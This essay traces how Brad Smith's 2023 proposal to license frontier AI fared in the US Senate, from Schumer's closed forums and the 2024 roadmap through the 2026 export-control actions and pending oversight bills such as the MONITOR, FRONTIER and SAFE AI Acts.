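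It is unclear how much candour the Senate gained by closing the doors. The leaked remarks are close to what the same people were saying in public. Krishna opposed licences in both places, and Zuckerberg promoted open-source AI, which Meta was already releasing. Confino observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. More candid remarks may not have leaked. Harris and Raskin criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, which Schumer's round table made easier than a hearing would have. But they then described the exchange on their podcast, so they apparently did not need secrecy.

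The ban on questions from most senators at the first forum also weakened the case for closing it to the public. A private meeting lets senators who know little about AI ask basic questions that they might be embarrassed to ask on television. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* made this argument, warning that prepared remarks from chief executives were of limited use if the aim was to let lawmakers ask questions "without the fear of looking uninformed".

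Some senators found the forum worthwhile anyway. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Others worried that it would lead nowhere.

Schumer and Rounds said the day after the meeting that at least some later forums would probably be open to the press, but in December Miller still described the nine-part series as private. The hosts made one concession after the first meeting, when the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer published *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, with links to participants' texts. Publishing such statements, which would have been just as easy in September, lets outsiders check a speaker's main claims while keeping the discussion private.

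### Smith in public and in private

At the hearing on 12 September, Hawley thanked Smith for being willing to answer questions in public and in front of the press. He noted that Smith's "counterparts in industry" would gather the next day, and said of the open hearing, "that's the way that this ought to be done". This slightly overstated the contrast, because Smith was very probably at the private meeting too.

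Blumenthal welcomed the forum as a way to educate senators and called his own work complementary to Schumer's. He also hoped some of the forum's guests would testify before his subcommittee, and said he would invite "more than a few of them".

Smith testified under oath in a session that lasted two hours and 17 minutes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, his prepared statement and his later written answers are all public. Reporters could also follow the argument as it happened. The Hill's *Hawley presses Microsoft president over minimum age for AI-powered tool*, for instance, covered Hawley's attempt to get Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat.

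At the hearing, Hawley also asked whether Microsoft was too closely tied to China. He said it had 10,000 employees there, recruited from state-owned organisations to which they later returned. Smith accepted the number but denied that employees came and went in this way. He added that China provided only 1.5% of Microsoft's global revenue, and Hawley replied that the company could therefore afford to leave. Smith argued that American companies operating in China were better off keeping their data with Microsoft than with a Chinese provider.

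Hawley also raised MS-Celeb, a collection of 10 million face images. Hawley said Microsoft had released it in 2016 without people's consent and that China had used it to train facial recognition systems. Smith said he was not familiar with that use and offered to send information. He doubted that the collection had made much difference, because China already had so much data of its own.

Senators could also return to an earlier answer. Mazie Hirono had asked which jobs AI would eliminate, and Smith named taking orders at a fast-food drive-through, which he said involved no creativity. Hawley later asked whether it was really progress for young workers to lose a first job like that. Smith said he had been making a prediction, not calling it a good thing, and that the technology should help people without a college education earn more.

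But publicity also had a drawback, which Smith joked about. When Hawley pressed him to raise the age limit on the spot, he said his colleagues had one principle for him: "Don't go out and make news without talking to them first." Venkatasubramanian's trade-off applies here too. An executive might be more flexible in a private room, but it would be hard to hold him to a promise made there.

The forum's main advantage over the hearing was that it reached more senators. More than 60 attended the forum, while the hearing's transcript lists seven, and at one point Hawley joked that he was the only one sitting there. The senators may well have needed to learn about AI, since John Kennedy told the hearing that most of them knew little more than that it might make life much better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He thought the Senate was not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill.

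However, the closed doors do not explain the September turnout. The eighth and ninth forums were also private, and Miller named only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth and five at the ninth. Senators probably came in September mainly for the famous guests, who might have drawn a similar crowd to an open meeting.

Ossoff's questions at the hearing showed how much Smith had left undecided about who would need a licence, and anyone can read the answers. If Smith or Nadella defended licensing at the forum, a much larger group of senators heard them, but nobody outside the room can check how they answered Krishna.

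## What became of licensing in the Senate's 2024 roadmap and afterwards

Microsoft sent someone to three of the eight later forums. Allyson Knox, who worked on education policy for the company, attended the workforce session on 1 November 2023. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Knox (2023) quoted a passage from Smith's September testimony about AI's benefits and "potential perils", but left out his case for licences. She asked Congress to let students use Pell Grants for short courses in AI skills, to expand apprenticeships and to help small businesses train their staff. Since the session was about work, we can infer little from the omission about whether Microsoft still wanted licences.

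Matt Masterson, who handled information integrity at Microsoft, went to the elections session a week later. William Chappell, a vice president and chief technology officer for the company's strategic missions, attended the national security session on 6 December.

The eighth forum, on long-term risks, would have been the best place to discuss licensing. It took place on the same day as Chappell's forum. OpenAI and Anthropic each had someone there, but Microsoft did not. According to the hosts' summary, participants differed widely on how likely a catastrophe was, but mostly agreed that managing the risks would take more research and collaboration.

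### What the senators recommended

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young released the Senate AI roadmap on 15 May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). In it, the senators proposed neither a licensing regime nor a new regulator.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group only advised companies to evaluate their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". It asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require an evaluation before deployment. Such a framework would have provided criteria for a rule, but Congress would still have had to write and pass the rule.

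Participants had suggested several ways to decide which systems a future law should cover, from measuring the computing power behind a model to classifying systems by their use. The senators preferred to focus on what a system could do, with substitute measures where nobody could yet test that directly. Microsoft had proposed something very similar in 2023, starting with computing power and moving on to capabilities. But the senators did not say where they got the idea, and they had heard from many other people, so the similarity is not evidence that Microsoft persuaded them.

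The rest of Smith's list fared unevenly:

| Smith's request in 2023 | The roadmap's nearest recommendation |
|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | Work out when to require evaluation before deployment |
| Licences for data centres | Support physical and cyber security standards |
| An independent oversight body | More money for NIST and its AI Safety Institute |
| Safety brakes in critical infrastructure | Develop standards for using AI in critical infrastructure |
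| Customer checks by cloud operators | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Consider incentives for software makers to supply information on where content came from |
| Standards for federal contractors | Test AI systems that the government buys against relevant standards |
| Existing law for most applications | Apply existing law consistently and fill any gaps |

The last two rows are the closest matches. On critical infrastructure, the senators wanted legislation to advance the standards but did not mention a way to switch a system off. Elsewhere they asked committees to consider whether some high-impact tasks needed a "human in the loop", a requirement that would serve only part of a safety brake's purpose.

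On banning particular uses of AI, the senators were closer to Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who had testified beside Smith. They encouraged committees to consider banning AI for social scoring and to review whether other uses should be banned or tightly limited.

The senators were most specific about money. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, and to get there as soon as possible. FedScoop reported that the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel from industry and academia that issued its conclusions in 2021. One participant in the first forum had already asked for the same sum. According to the senators, everyone at the second forum agreed on at least $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

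The roadmap's summary of the first forum does not mention the disagreement over licences, although the senators had promised in their introduction to identify areas of disagreement as well as consensus. They recorded only that all attendees saw an important role for government in supporting innovation and setting guardrails, roughly what Schumer's show of hands had established.

### How others read the roadmap

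In *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, the lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) contrasted the roadmap with Europe's approach and noted that the senators did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* was warmer, praising the senators for carefully balancing AI's possible benefits and harms.

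In the roadmap, the senators described their recommendations as areas of consensus rather than "an exhaustive menu of policy proposals", and said that they had always meant to complement the work of committees. This explains why they did not draft a law, but it does not fully explain why they left licensing out. They endorsed several bills by number, including one to give researchers access to computing power and data. They could also have asked a committee to examine the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, then eight months old, without endorsing it.

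The search for consensus probably explains the omission better. Participants in the first forum had disagreed about licences, while everyone at the second had supported research funding. A document limited to points of agreement would include research funding but not licences.

### Smith's forecasts

After the hearing in September 2023, Smith told GeekWire that an executive order might come that autumn and build on the companies' voluntary commitments. He guessed that "some legislation" might start to move forward later, in 2024, because the executive branch usually acted faster than Congress.

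He was right about the order, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, but not to get permission before releasing a model. President Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025.

Smith had guessed that legislation would start to move in Congress, and it did, but it stopped before becoming law. Senator Maria Cantwell later said that the Senate Commerce Committee had passed seven bills in 2024, which then "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. The ones she described dealt with NIST standards, education and small business. Smith had not predicted that the legislation would include licensing.

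### The 2025 hearing

Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. The committee's new chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by warning against European-style regulation. He promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox" that would remove barriers to adopting AI.

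Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that all four witnesses urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman reversed his position most clearly. Two years after asking senators for a licensing regime, he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He also did not think NIST needed to set standards, though he said they could help.

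Smith's change is harder to define. In his written testimony, he called for faster federal permits for the energy AI needed and more government data for training models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). He argued that the country was relying on 50-year-old infrastructure that could not meet electricity demand. At the hearing, he said the race with China would depend mainly on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

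These were requests for government to help the industry grow, made at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and they show that Smith's priorities had clearly changed since 2023. They do not show that he had renounced his 2023 proposal. Such requests are compatible with licensing, just as an airline can want both new runways and certified aircraft, and Lima-Strong did not quote Smith joining Altman's attack on vetting.

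The federal government's position had changed too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasted the period when OpenAI openly advocated licences with a later one when the federal government opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. An executive asking for licences in 2025 would have been opposing the president and the committee's chairman.

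That October, Smith still told a conference in Seattle that society should set guardrails early. He said the lesson from social media was to debate such questions "before technology answers them for us" (GeekWire, 2025). But he was talking about the purpose of AI, and the article contains no proposal for a federal law.

### Smith's position in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the government was restricting frontier models without a licensing law. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to give only government-vetted partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, when Nolan published an interview with Smith.

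An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of models before release and expressly avoided a formal licensing system. Critics nevertheless told Nolan that the policy looked like licensing without a law behind it. The comparison is partly apt, because the Commerce Department took a model off the market, as a regulator with licensing powers can. But a licence applicant would normally know the criteria beforehand, and neither company had a published standard to work from.

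The Senate's 2024 roadmap asked committees to work out when, if ever, the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. In 2026 the department used export controls with no such standard in place, and legal experts doubted that the law suited models that customers reach over the internet.

Smith thought the government was right to act on the risk, but complained that it "only had one regulatory tool", which was never meant for the purpose. He said frontier models needed assessment before release and that officials should have enough power to do their job without being "heavy-handed". He also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. He said foreign customers would not buy American technology unless they were confident the supply would continue.

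Smith was more specific in a BBC interview in October. He wanted independent evaluators to vet new developments, an "emergency brake", and a law requiring companies to write incident reports, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026). Companies would also have to tell a "victim" when a rogue AI agent had broken into its systems. He contrasted AI with washing machines and milk, which already had to meet safety rules.

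Smith called for global rules and thought Britain was well placed to lead. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests major models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The next day, in Dublin, he urged companies and governments to move quickly on safety standards that the public could trust (AFP, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

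Much of this resembles what Smith supported in 2023. The emergency brake is similar to his safety brake, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which he had endorsed, also included incident reports. His original plan also called for outside experts to test frontier models. Neither Nolan nor Reuters reports Smith asking for a licence or rejecting one.

The difference matters if an evaluator decides that a model is dangerous and there is no licence to refuse. In October 2026, Smith called for evaluators but was not reported as saying who would act on a bad result. In July he had complained that the government lacked the right tools, which suggests that he wanted it to have some power to intervene. So he had kept the aim of checking models before release but left open how to enforce it.

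### The bills before Congress

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI proposals across the two chambers in September 2026. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three years after publishing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

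Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that a law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. In early December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the current bills, it is the closest to what Smith requested in 2023.

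Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a "full-on licensing regime" and compare it with two other proposals. All three, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release |
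| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Rep. Don Beyer and others) | Government evaluators inside companies | Standards set by government, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

A power to block is weaker than a licence in one way, because the regulator has to find the danger and act in time, while a licensing requirement keeps the model off the market until the regulator approves it. The difference is smaller when the law also requires tests before release, as the SAFE AI Act would.

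The SAFE AI Act also covers models a company uses only internally, which closes part of the gap Smith left in 2023 when he preferred to license deployment rather than training. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it for anything, including developing the next one. The government could also limit the resources companies put into development. The drawback is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues point out, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

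Smith's October interviews came before the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, so he was not endorsing either. His call for independent evaluators fits the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts better than the SAFE AI Act, which relies on government staff. But only the MONITOR Act would require prior approval, as he had asked in 2023.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal backing from both parties, with the support of Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and it is still a discussion draft. The original FRONTIER Act also had backing from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led it with Trahan, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) named two more Republican sponsors in July. Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised bill, though she says they are still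 talking.

Bills also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan get hearings and votes, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Trump's position is hard to predict from his administration's record. Its June order avoided licensing, but Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Meanwhile, the White House has again moved ahead of Congress, with its SI Force giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.
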